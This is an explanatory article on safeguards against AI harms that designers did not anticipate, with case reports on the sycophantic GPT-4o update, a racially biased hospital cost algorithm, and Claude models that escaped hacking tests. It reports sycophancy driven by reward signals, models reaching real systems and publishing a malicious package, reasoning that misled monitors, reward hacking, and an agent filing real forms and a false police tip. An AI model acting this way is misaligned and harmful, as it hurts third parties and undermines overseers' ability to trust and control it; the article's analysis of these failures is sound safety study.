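# Safeguards against AI harms that designers did not anticipate

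## The problem of harms nobody thought to prevent

People who build AI systems usually guard against harm by listing the harms they expect, then testing for each one or blocking it. An *unanticipated harm* is one that nobody on the project had recorded as something to test for or prevent, even if somebody could have foreseen it. A *safeguard* is any technical measure, procedure or institution meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Some safeguards work only for harms on the list, while others can help with unanticipated ones.

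A company that runs a chatbot might train a filter on ten kinds of harmful text, such as threats, fraud and instructions for making weapons. If an eleventh kind appears after release, the filter may let it through because the training data contained no examples of it. Users can still report the eleventh kind to a complaints address as easily as the other ten. And if the problem began with a recent update, the company can withdraw that update before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

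How well a filter catches a kind of harm it wasn't trained on depends on the kind. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), researchers trained a small filter to sort users' prompts into safe and unsafe, then trained a second version without any examples of four topics chosen at random. They compared the two using F1, a score out of 100 that is high only when a filter catches most unsafe prompts and raises few false alarms. The second version did about as well as the first on disinformation (98.9 for both), fraud (88.9, down from 89.9) and violence (100, up from 98.7), but on copyright violations the score fell from 87.3 to 62.2. A likely reason is that a request for help with fraud resembles other harmful requests, whereas a request for the text of a novel looks like an ordinary one. This was also a fairly easy test of unanticipated harms, since the people who labelled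 the data had already thought of all four topics.

Blocking a new kind of harm is easier than noticing that it is new. *ProGuard* (2025) tested whether guard models, which screen for harmful material, could notice when a harm was missing from their list. It randomly removed half the categories from several safety taxonomies (lists of harm categories with definitions), then asked the models whether unsafe content fell inside or outside the shortened list. Most of the models struggled. A filter can therefore block an unfamiliar harm under a familiar label, leaving the company's list unchanged.

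Lists of harms now in use also have gaps. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, read the definitions of 174 categories in 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and policies, including ones from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Of the 144 that were clear enough to classify, 104 described what a model produces, 25 what a user intends, and 15 the user's own condition or the system's effect on it. None covered a child who tells a chatbot that another person is hurting them. The lists do include child abuse, but as content that a model must not produce or a user must not seek.

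Egal and Taskin then tried five invented messages on six consumer chatbots. In one, a child mentions harm at home in the middle of a homework question. None of the 30 replies asked the open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots did recognise abuse when the child described it as happening to a friend and asked how to keep it secret. Egal and Taskin infer that chatbots recognise what resembles the harms that developers already screen for. The 30 replies cannot settle that, because the message about the friend was also explicit, which could explain why the chatbots recognised the abuse. The gap in the lists is better established, since anyone can check it by reading the definitions.

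### Failures of imagination

In 2020 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, began asking authors to state the broader impact of their work, including possible misuse and the consequences of failure. Prompted by the new rule, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) asked in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* why researchers find these impacts so hard to describe. They argue that researchers suffer from what the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called "failures of imagination", meaning that they imagine the future too simply to capture how complicated it will be.

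Clarke used "failure of imagination" narrowly, to describe a forecaster who reasons correctly from all the available facts but does not admit that vital facts might still be undiscovered. He contrasted this with a "failure of nerve", in which experts have the facts but cannot believe what follows from them (the passage is reproduced in Fabius Maximus' 2017 blog post *Arthur C. Clarke*). Boyarskaya and colleagues regard failure of nerve as the lesser worry in AI, where people already treat almost any problem as one that AI could solve. That seems right about what the technology can do but is less convincing about harm, since a team can hear a warning, follow the argument and still not take it seriously.

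Researchers give three reasons why harms from AI are hard to project. First, harms depend on context. Developers first built general sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, to assess product reviews. Others later used such programs to predict suicidal intent, where the same error does far more harm. Second, harms are open-ended. They extend well beyond the two types into which much of the research sorted them, the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities and the demeaning portrayal of groups. They can also affect people who never use the system, such as an academic whom students rate on a website. Third, harms are often unobservable. If a recommendation system nudges someone towards a belief, the developer can't measure the loss of autonomy directly and has to find a measurable substitute.

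Boyarskaya and colleagues doubt that checklists, the obvious remedy, are enough. Even well-researched checklists tend to be general and often ignore differences between technologies, uses and the people affected. They also leave their writers' assumptions hidden and may narrow what readers consider.

Boyarskaya and colleagues read the impact statements in 35 NeurIPS papers. Some authors blamed possible harm entirely on malicious users or careless engineers. Others counted a technical advance as a benefit in itself, or treated theoretical work as exempt from the question. One paper stated that a failure of its method "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". In better statements, authors admitted uncertainty or named the particular people who might suffer. Boyarskaya and colleagues give no counts, and they could assess only what authors chose to write. They observe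 that some authors used the statement as a sales pitch, and those authors may have left out harms they had imagined. They call their diagnosis of failed imagination a conjecture, and this evidence supports about as much as that.

### Never imagined, judged unlikely, or known and left alone

Suppose a homework chatbot gives a pupil dangerous advice about combining two medicines. Perhaps it never occurred to the team that pupils would ask about medicines. Perhaps somebody raised the possibility, but the team decided it would almost never happen. Or perhaps testers reported the problem and managers released the product on schedule anyway. The harm to the pupil is the same in each case, but the remedies are very different.

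If nobody imagined the harm, the team needs people who know different things, ways to search for harms without a list, and safeguards that work whatever the harm turns out to be. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) distinguishes surprises that are new to everyone from those that are new only to the assessors. The problem with the medicines was the second kind, because a pharmacist could have told the team about them. When someone already has the knowledge, asking them takes much less work than research.

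Aven counts a harm that the team imagined but judged unlikely as a further kind of surprise. More brainstorming doesn't help in this case, because either the estimate was wrong or it was reasonable and the team was unlucky. It helps to record the estimate and the reasons for it, then compare them with what happens in use. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, object that current assessments often rest on undocumented assumptions. In their method, adapted from nuclear power and aerospace, assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each placement. A later reader can then find the step that failed, although the record doesn't make a bad estimate any better.

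Better foresight would not have prevented a harm that people knew about and did nothing to stop. In *Unintended by Design*, Parvin and Pollock (2020) describe a conversation, combined from several real ones, between a scholar and an enthusiast for "smart city" traffic control. The scholar raises mass surveillance, hacking and the queue that an ambulance will still meet at the hospital after a faster journey. The enthusiast agrees that there are always "unintended consequences" and takes the discussion no further. Parvin and Pollock argue that people now use this phrase for harms that anyone could have anticipated but that fall outside the designers' remit. A composite anecdote cannot show how common this is, but it does show why the word "unintended" misleads. A doctor who prescribes a drug anticipates its side effects without intending them. To prevent harms that people know about and leave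 alone, someone needs the authority to stop a release, and there need to be consequences when nobody does.

These conditions can overlap in real cases. In a 1936 article that Parvin and Pollock summarise, the sociologist Robert Merton named ignorance and error as causes of unanticipated consequences, along with the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider what else may follow. That is partly a failure to imagine and partly a choice. An organisation can also be in several conditions at once, as when a tester knows of a problem that a manager thinks improbable and a designer has never heard of.

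A harm counts as unanticipated if the project did not list it as something to prevent. The definition relies on the project's records because outsiders can inspect a record but not what people had in mind. Harms that nobody imagined therefore count, as do harms that the team dismissed as unlikely and left off its list. A harm that the team listed but failed to prevent does not.

### Known and unknown risks

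Another common way to sort risks distinguishes "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns". According to Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), engineers were already familiar with the distinction in the 1950s, and it became famous when US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld used it at a news briefing in 2002. Wisakanto and colleagues turn it into a grid that sorts AI risks by whether the assessors are aware of them and whether anyone understands them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same grid.

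| | Assessors are aware of the risk | Assessors are not aware of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **People understand it** | *Known known:* a model produces toxic text, which testers measure with established sets of prompts | *Unknown known:* a child mentions abuse in passing, a pattern familiar to child-protection researchers but absent from chatbot safety lists |
| **People do not understand it** | *Known unknown:* a more powerful model suddenly gains new abilities, which developers expect without knowing what form they will take | *Unknown unknown:* several AI agents interact and begin to behave harmfully in a way that nobody had predicted |

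The example of the interacting agents comes from Yu and colleagues. The behaviour is no longer an unknown unknown, because researchers have seen and described it. Any other example in that cell would have the same flaw.

Wisakanto and colleagues suggest measurement for known knowns, scenarios for known unknowns, and monitoring after release and critical reviews of assumptions for unknown knowns. For unknown unknowns they can offer only exploration, repeated assessment and a generous margin in the risk estimate. In practice, most safety benchmarks address known knowns, the easiest cell, where Yu and colleagues place 170 of the 210 they reviewed.

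The grid classifies risks by what people know about them, regardless of how they respond. The medicine problem that testers reported and managers ignored would count as a known known, as would risks that a company handles well.

### How much foresight a safeguard needs

Every safeguard requires some foresight. In *Risk and Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and his co-author Adam Wildavsky contrast two general strategies for dealing with risk. Anticipation requires people to know what the harm will be, how probable it is and what remedy works. Resilience relies on general resources, such as knowledge, wealth and organisation, that people can use to recover from unexpected problems. They use the contrast to argue against much health and safety regulation, but that conclusion does not follow for every technology, least of all where the first failure is irreversible. Their more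 modest claim, that resilience needs much less prediction than anticipation does, is easier to accept.

A filter for named categories relies heavily on anticipating harms, because somebody has to name the categories. Tests of what a model can do rely on it almost as much. Evaluators have to know which capabilities to investigate, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, and a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that no human evaluator would think to look for.

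An allow list permits only certain uses, so designers don't have to list harms. But they must judge correctly which uses are safe, and Boyarskaya and colleagues add that those uses may not serve everyone who needs the system. A spending limit on an AI agent caps the loss whatever the cause, but whoever set the limit assumed the loss would be financial.

Even the complaints address works only if people realise that they have been harmed, know where to write and expect an answer. The child in Egal and Taskin's homework message asks for nothing and will not file a complaint. Withdrawing an update requires someone to decide that the new behaviour is bad enough to justify it, and it does not repair damage already done. Each of these measures depends on some idea of what counts as bad, which can be as narrow as one category of text or as broad as "users are unhappy". A broader idea catches more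 unanticipated harms but also produces more false alarms.

### Where safeguards act

*Practitioners* (anyone who designs, builds, tests or releases an AI system) and outsiders can intervene at several points in the system's life. Choosing when to intervene involves a dilemma, which Boyarskaya and colleagues quote from David Collingridge's work on the social control of technology. Change is easy early on, when nobody can see the need for it, but slow and expensive by the time the need is plain.

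| Point in the system's life | Safeguards that act there |
|---|---|
| Design | Limits on what the system can reach or do |
| Training | Selection of training data; training the model to refuse some requests |
| Testing before release | Benchmarks, red teaming, auditing |
| Decision to release | Frontier safety frameworks; release to a few users first |
| Use | Filters, spending limits, withdrawal of an update, post-deployment monitoring |
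| After a problem | Retrospective review, incident reports |
| Any point, from outside | External oversight |

The early safeguards deal mostly with *hazards*, which are states of a system that can lead to harm but have not yet done so. For example, an agent might hold a password it does not need. Removing the password helps even if nobody has worked out how the agent might misuse it.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *red teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a system behave badly. They may look for examples of problems already on a list; in *open-ended red teaming*, they also look for new kinds of problems. *Auditing* a model means investigating it for hidden or unintended behaviour without being told what that behaviour is. A *frontier safety framework* is an AI company's published policy on how it identifies and manages severe risks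 from its most capable models.

*Post-deployment monitoring* measures a system's behavior and effects once people are using it. *Retrospective review* searches records for problems that nobody noticed when they occurred, so it depends on someone having kept the records. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or broke a safety rule, and a *near miss* is one that could have caused harm but did not. *External oversight* is scrutiny by people the company does not employ or direct, such as auditors, regulators, independent researchers and courts.

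## Case reports: harms that passed the checks in place

A case report reconstructs one failure, including what people checked, what they assumed and how the harm was discovered. Three of the best-documented cases involve a chatbot, a program that ranks hospital patients and a series of security tests. In each case, the designers had taken precautions, but these relied on the same mistaken assumption as the design.

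### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

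OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. It tested the model with questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experts spent hours talking to it in what staff called "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used it.

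In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal treated a thumbs-up as the mark of a good reply. It often is, but people also give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with changes to the chatbot's memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

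Suppose, for illustration, that users ask whether their weak business plans are ready for investors, and that candid replies get a thumbs-up 50% of the time while flattering ones get it 70% of the time. Training on thumbs-ups then pushes the model towards flattery. If an A/B test compares the old and new models partly by counting thumbs-ups, the new, more flattering model scores higher. A test that uses the same measure as the training can't reveal that the measure is flawed. OpenAI concedes only that its A/B tests lacked "the right signals", but its description of the tests supports this stronger criticism.

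Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. No launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet brought their work into the release process. Managers therefore had to weigh good scores and satisfied users against the unease of a few testers. They released the update, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

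By Sunday 27 April, two days after the full release, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that the new model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. The new tests should catch another flattering model. The second change could matter more for harms nobody has listed, since a tester can report that something feels wrong without being able to name it.

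The problem was foreseeable in general terms. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had found that larger language models tended to repeat a user's opinions back to them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants, two of them OpenAI's. They also analysed people's choices between pairs of replies and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. OpenAI described a very similar mechanism two years later.

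OpenAI's own staff had also discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. On a strict reading, OpenAI had anticipated this harm but had not made preventing it a criterion for launch. It could less easily have predicted that several individually harmless changes would add up to such a large effect. The stakes had changed too. OpenAI acknowledges that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

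### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

Hospitals in the United States run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so many hospitals use an algorithm to decide who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used commercial product at a large teaching hospital. The paper cites industry estimates that health systems apply such algorithms to about 200 million Americans a year.

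The developers considered bias at least enough to exclude race from the algorithm's inputs. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of their care over the following year, and the developers assumed that cost could stand in for medical need. Other developers made the same assumption, which seemed reasonable because sick people generally cost more to treat than healthy ones.

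The predictions were accurate for both races. Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs, so a comparison of predicted and actual costs would have shown very little bias.

But cost depends on how much care people receive as well as on how much they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including weaker trust between Black patients and their doctors and practical obstacles to reaching care, which affect poorer patients even when they have insurance. A patient who had gone without treatment had low costs, so the algorithm gave that patient a low score.

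The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

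Outside researchers found the bias, and they needed unusual access to do so. They had both the algorithm's scores and the same patients' medical records, including results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, so they could compare the scores with the patients' actual health. The records dated from 2013 to 2015 and the study appeared in October 2019, so the bias went unreported for at least four years. An individual patient or doctor could hardly have spotted it, because nothing about a single low score would have revealed it.

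The remedy was fairly simple once someone had found the cause. Using the same hospital's data, Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model to predict costs and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The researchers approached the developer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. When the researchers and the developer changed the target to a combination of health and cost, that excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

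The developers had anticipated that using race directly could cause racial bias, but not that using cost as the target could also cause it. Researchers who study inequality in health care had known for years that Black Americans often receive less care for the same illness, so the risk was an unknown known in the grid of known and unknown risks. A colleague from that field might have questioned the use of cost at the design stage, and testing against any independent measure of health would have exposed the problem.

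### Security tests that reached real organisations

The third failure happened during safety testing. Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can hack by giving a model a fictional scenario and telling it to break into another machine and retrieve secret information. For these tests, Anthropic turns off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products, to learn what the underlying model can do. The tests are safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

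Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. Both companies thought the machines had no internet access, and the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without access. Neither company had carefully checked every possible connection before the tests began.

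Little else was in place to stop a model that got out. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for the most part it reviewed only a sample of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) afterwards. Earlier in the year, the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy, and had tightened the isolation of its own systems. That effort overlooked tests, especially those run by other companies, perhaps because a test range full of invented companies looks harmless.

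Four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems across seven test runs. One attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data from a working database. Another uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An experimental model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

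None of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic began looking for incidents only on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and it published its account within a week. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

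The fourth incident took longer to find. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the transcripts that needed checking, and the agent missed a batch of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

Anthropic responded by widening the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The company found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

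That result is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. Finding all four known incidents is a weak test, because a search with only a 70% chance of catching each one would still catch all four about a quarter of the time. A model's reasoning can also mislead AI reviewers. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident with the malicious package because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The wider search may not have had this weakness, but if it did, its reviewers could have dismissed correct suspicions and left other incidents undetected.

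### From a configuration error to a fault in the models

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It said the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September, after further investigation, it withdrew much of that account and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

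The new explanation rested partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of output from the run without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to identify the output as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue ("biased reasoning") and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task ("recklessness").

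Anthropic had already described milder forms of both in the reports it publishes with its models. But none of its hacking exercises had tested the situation that brought them out, which combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution. ChatGPT's developers had likewise known of its tendency to flatter but had no test for the conditions in which it would do damage.

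Some of the changes that followed address that gap. Anthropic now tests models on a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution. In a simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Other measures should help in situations nobody has thought of. Anthropic built a program that blocks a model's action when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, then ends the task and alerts a human. It also asked outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to verify that every exercise can be solved. To address the original mistake, prompts should now tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured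 the machine, when the old statement would be false and might lead the model to misread everything it finds.

### Practice forms on live websites

The wider search had found no other incidents as serious as the four. Anthropic then looked for less serious ones, including in tests where it had deliberately given models internet access. On 9 October it reported several kinds in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), among them models "submitting a sensitive form on a real website".

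The US State Department received some of these forms. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a department official who said that an Anthropic model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website. The department processed none of them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the model's task was to fill in a practice version of the form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model filed incomplete applications on the real site. If Cross's account is right, the people who set up the test had assumed that the practice page would load and that the model would stay on it.

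Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September, according to the government, and informed the State Department on 8 October. By then, the May application had gone unnoticed for more than four months. Apparently no one at the department had traced the forms to an AI model either, which is understandable, since an incomplete application from a machine may look much like one that a person abandoned.

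A false police tip from the same set of disclosures shows how a list of forbidden actions can omit a harmful one. In July, Anthropic had a model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model landed on a page about an unsolved murder and used its form to tell the police that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the delay before it heard from Anthropic "unacceptable".

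Whoever wrote those instructions had thought quite carefully about harmful actions, but the ban on submitting "anything destructive", which might seem to cover a false tip, left the model to judge what counts as destructive. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That blocks both the visa forms and the police tip, and would block other misuse of websites that nobody has imagined. Until then, Anthropic cannot test how its models behave on the real web, where customers will use them.

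### How far case reports can be trusted

OpenAI's testers correctly felt that something was off, but that warning looks clearer in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often testers feel the same about updates that turn out to be fine. If they rarely object, managers disregarded strong evidence, but if they are uneasy about half of all updates, letting their unease block a launch would stop many harmless releases. The research on sycophancy is similarly hard to judge as a warning, because by early 2025 researchers had described many other ways in which chatbots could go wrong, and a team reading that literature would not have known which one was about to matter.

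The failures that people write up are also an unrepresentative sample. Anyone who opened ChatGPT that weekend could notice the flattery. A few researchers found the bias in the health-care algorithm because they had obtained both the scores and the medical records, and the same fault in a hospital that shares no data would probably have gone unreported. Journalists are more likely to cover a model that breaks into a company than one that makes thousands of slightly worse decisions. We can therefore learn from these cases how a harm gets past a check, but not which unanticipated harms are most common.

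The health-care algorithm is the most secure of these cases, because outsiders studied it and its developer confirmed their result. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated themselves and decided what to publish. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic's October report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. In a letter of 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a US congressman, complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested or answered his question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environments. Anthropic did publish the transcript of the package incident a week later, and its revised explanation was more critical of its own models than the first. Companies can evidently be candid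 when they investigate themselves, but readers who had only the July account would have misunderstood what went wrong.

Reports on failures don't count the harms that the same checks prevented. Anthropic's July figures give a crude rate of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that excludes the batch with the fourth incident, and nobody knows how many break-ins a properly sealed environment would have stopped. Anthropic also suspects that it averted worse incidents in the spring, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as tasks on which a model could earn rewards by cheating. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, and in simulations the model tried to break out and attack other systems. Models without that training misbehaved less.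 The experiment makes it plausible that the repairs prevented some harm, but it doesn't show how much.

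## Surveys of practice: what designers look for and why they miss things

A case report can show how one team missed a harm, but not whether other teams work the same way. To find out, researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who build AI systems, and have read the tests and policies these people publish. Interviews reveal people's reasons, at least as they remember and choose to tell them. Documents give fewer reasons but don't depend on memory.

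### Important, but nobody's routine

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities for *That's important, but*. Nine worked mainly on AI or closely related subjects, and about half had released a system to the public. All 20 agreed that researchers should think about unintended consequences throughout a project, and 18 could describe one that their own work had caused. Yet none looked for such consequences as a regular part of their research. Ten said they did not spend enough time on the question, and four said they spent none. They mostly considered it when a form such as a grant application or a conference's ethics statement required them to, or after something had gone wrong.

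One participant put a language-processing prototype online, expecting the usual handful of visitors. People submitted more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the participant spent nights repairing it before posting a disclaimer. Another learned of a problem from comments on Reddit and changed research topics. A third had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The participant had not anticipated this but came to accept it, because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

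Participants in the study by Do and colleagues gave several reasons for leaving the question of unanticipated harms to others. Some relied on university ethics boards, which review the risks to people who take part in a study. But US regulations bar these boards from weighing the consequences for wider society, so they do not provide the check these participants expected. Some assumed that research with good aims would do little harm. Others thought their prototypes too obscure to matter, although they had been recruited because their work could end up in public use. Participants also said that they had no method for the task and that thinking about consequences slowed down publication.

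Participants all agreed that anticipating unintended consequences is important, but this is weak evidence because the invitation had told them the study aimed to help researchers do so. Their admissions that they do little about it are more believable because they are unflattering. The interviews do contain some examples of foresight. One student's adviser had rejected an idea because people could use it to cause harm, but that depended on the student talking to the right person. The study covered academics, and it is now dated because it appeared before companies were selling AI agents in large numbers.

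### What developers of AI agents worry about

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who were building *AI agents*, programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as databases and web services. Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles that most worried them for their product, from a list of eight that included fairness, privacy and human wellbeing. They then rated certain risks from the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that combines several earlier frameworks, by their relevance to the product.

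In the interview, which lasted about an hour, developers described recent discussions of risk in their teams. They also ranked five risks, picked at random from those they had rated as relevant, and explained the order. Finally, they drew a diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes, its consequences and the controls for each. Lee and colleagues identified ten risks in what the developers said.

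| Risk | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| The model is inaccurate, and its errors build up over a long task | 19 |
| Nobody can explain or trace what the agent did | 16 |
| The agent leaks company secrets or personal information | 14 |
| Attackers, or the agent itself, damage connected tools and data | 10 |
| The agent breaks the rules its developers gave it | 8 |
| The agent behaves differently when given similar tasks | 8 |
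| It is unclear who is responsible for the agent's actions | 8 |
| Failures accumulate across linked models and tools | 7 |
| Delays accumulate across linked models and tools | 4 |
| An intruder gains access to the agent | 3 |

Some of these worries came from experience. A cybersecurity team had caught one developer's agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else on the machine. Another developer worried that an agent could violate its written rules, so that "the constraints are not really constraints". The Atlas, though broad, did not fully cover three of the ten risks: broken rules, accumulating failures and accumulating delays. Developers had noticed these problems, presumably because they had watched their own products go wrong.

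All ten are also ways a product can disappoint its owner or users. Lee and colleagues found that developers paid much less attention to harms further downstream, such as lost jobs and the erosion of users' privacy. An earlier survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries found that both were among the public's main concerns about AI. When developers explained their rankings, 14 cited the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would adopt it, 12 failures after launch and 11 legal compliance. One gave a low rank to the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

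Lee and colleagues offer an organisational explanation. Teams identify risks through procedures built around a product's usefulness, adoption and deployment, so harms to people not involved in these rarely come up. The evidence for this is better on jobs than on privacy, since 14 developers did raise leaks of confidential information, including customers' personal data. The format also left room to discuss jobs, because developers could have chosen human and social wellbeing as one of their three principles. Still, someone who spends an hour talking about inaccurate models may also have thought about unemployment, and Lee and colleagues do not conclude that the developers were unaware of it.

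All 35 interviewees worked for one company, which had an AI ethics board, and all had already tried to reduce the risks of an agent, so they were probably more alert to risks than the average developer. They still concentrated on risks close to the product. Developers with less experience of safety work are unlikely to do better, though nobody has repeated the interviews elsewhere to check.

### Costs, promotions and other people's responsibilities

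Developers often knew about a risk but had reasons not to address it. Of the 35 developers at IBM, 22 said safeguards added engineering work, 12 said they made the agent less useful, 10 said they competed with business priorities, and 9 said there was too little time. The loss of usefulness is hard to avoid because many safeguards restrict what an agent can do, and customers value agents for their capabilities. One developer said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

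Fifteen developers described risks in components that another team had built or in matters they considered somebody else's job. One said "I'm the tech guy" and described regulation as "not really my concern". One team found a security vulnerability in a tool it depended on. The team that had built the tool did not prioritize the repair, so the first team had to look for a workaround. More foresight would not have helped the first team, which already knew about the danger but could not fix it.

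Product managers set a team's priorities and help decide when a product is ready, and in earlier research engineers and ethics specialists described them as the people they had to persuade. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people who work in product management, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. The managers believed they had less power than their colleagues supposed. They upheld standards that senior leaders had set, and were often unsure what to do where leaders had set none.

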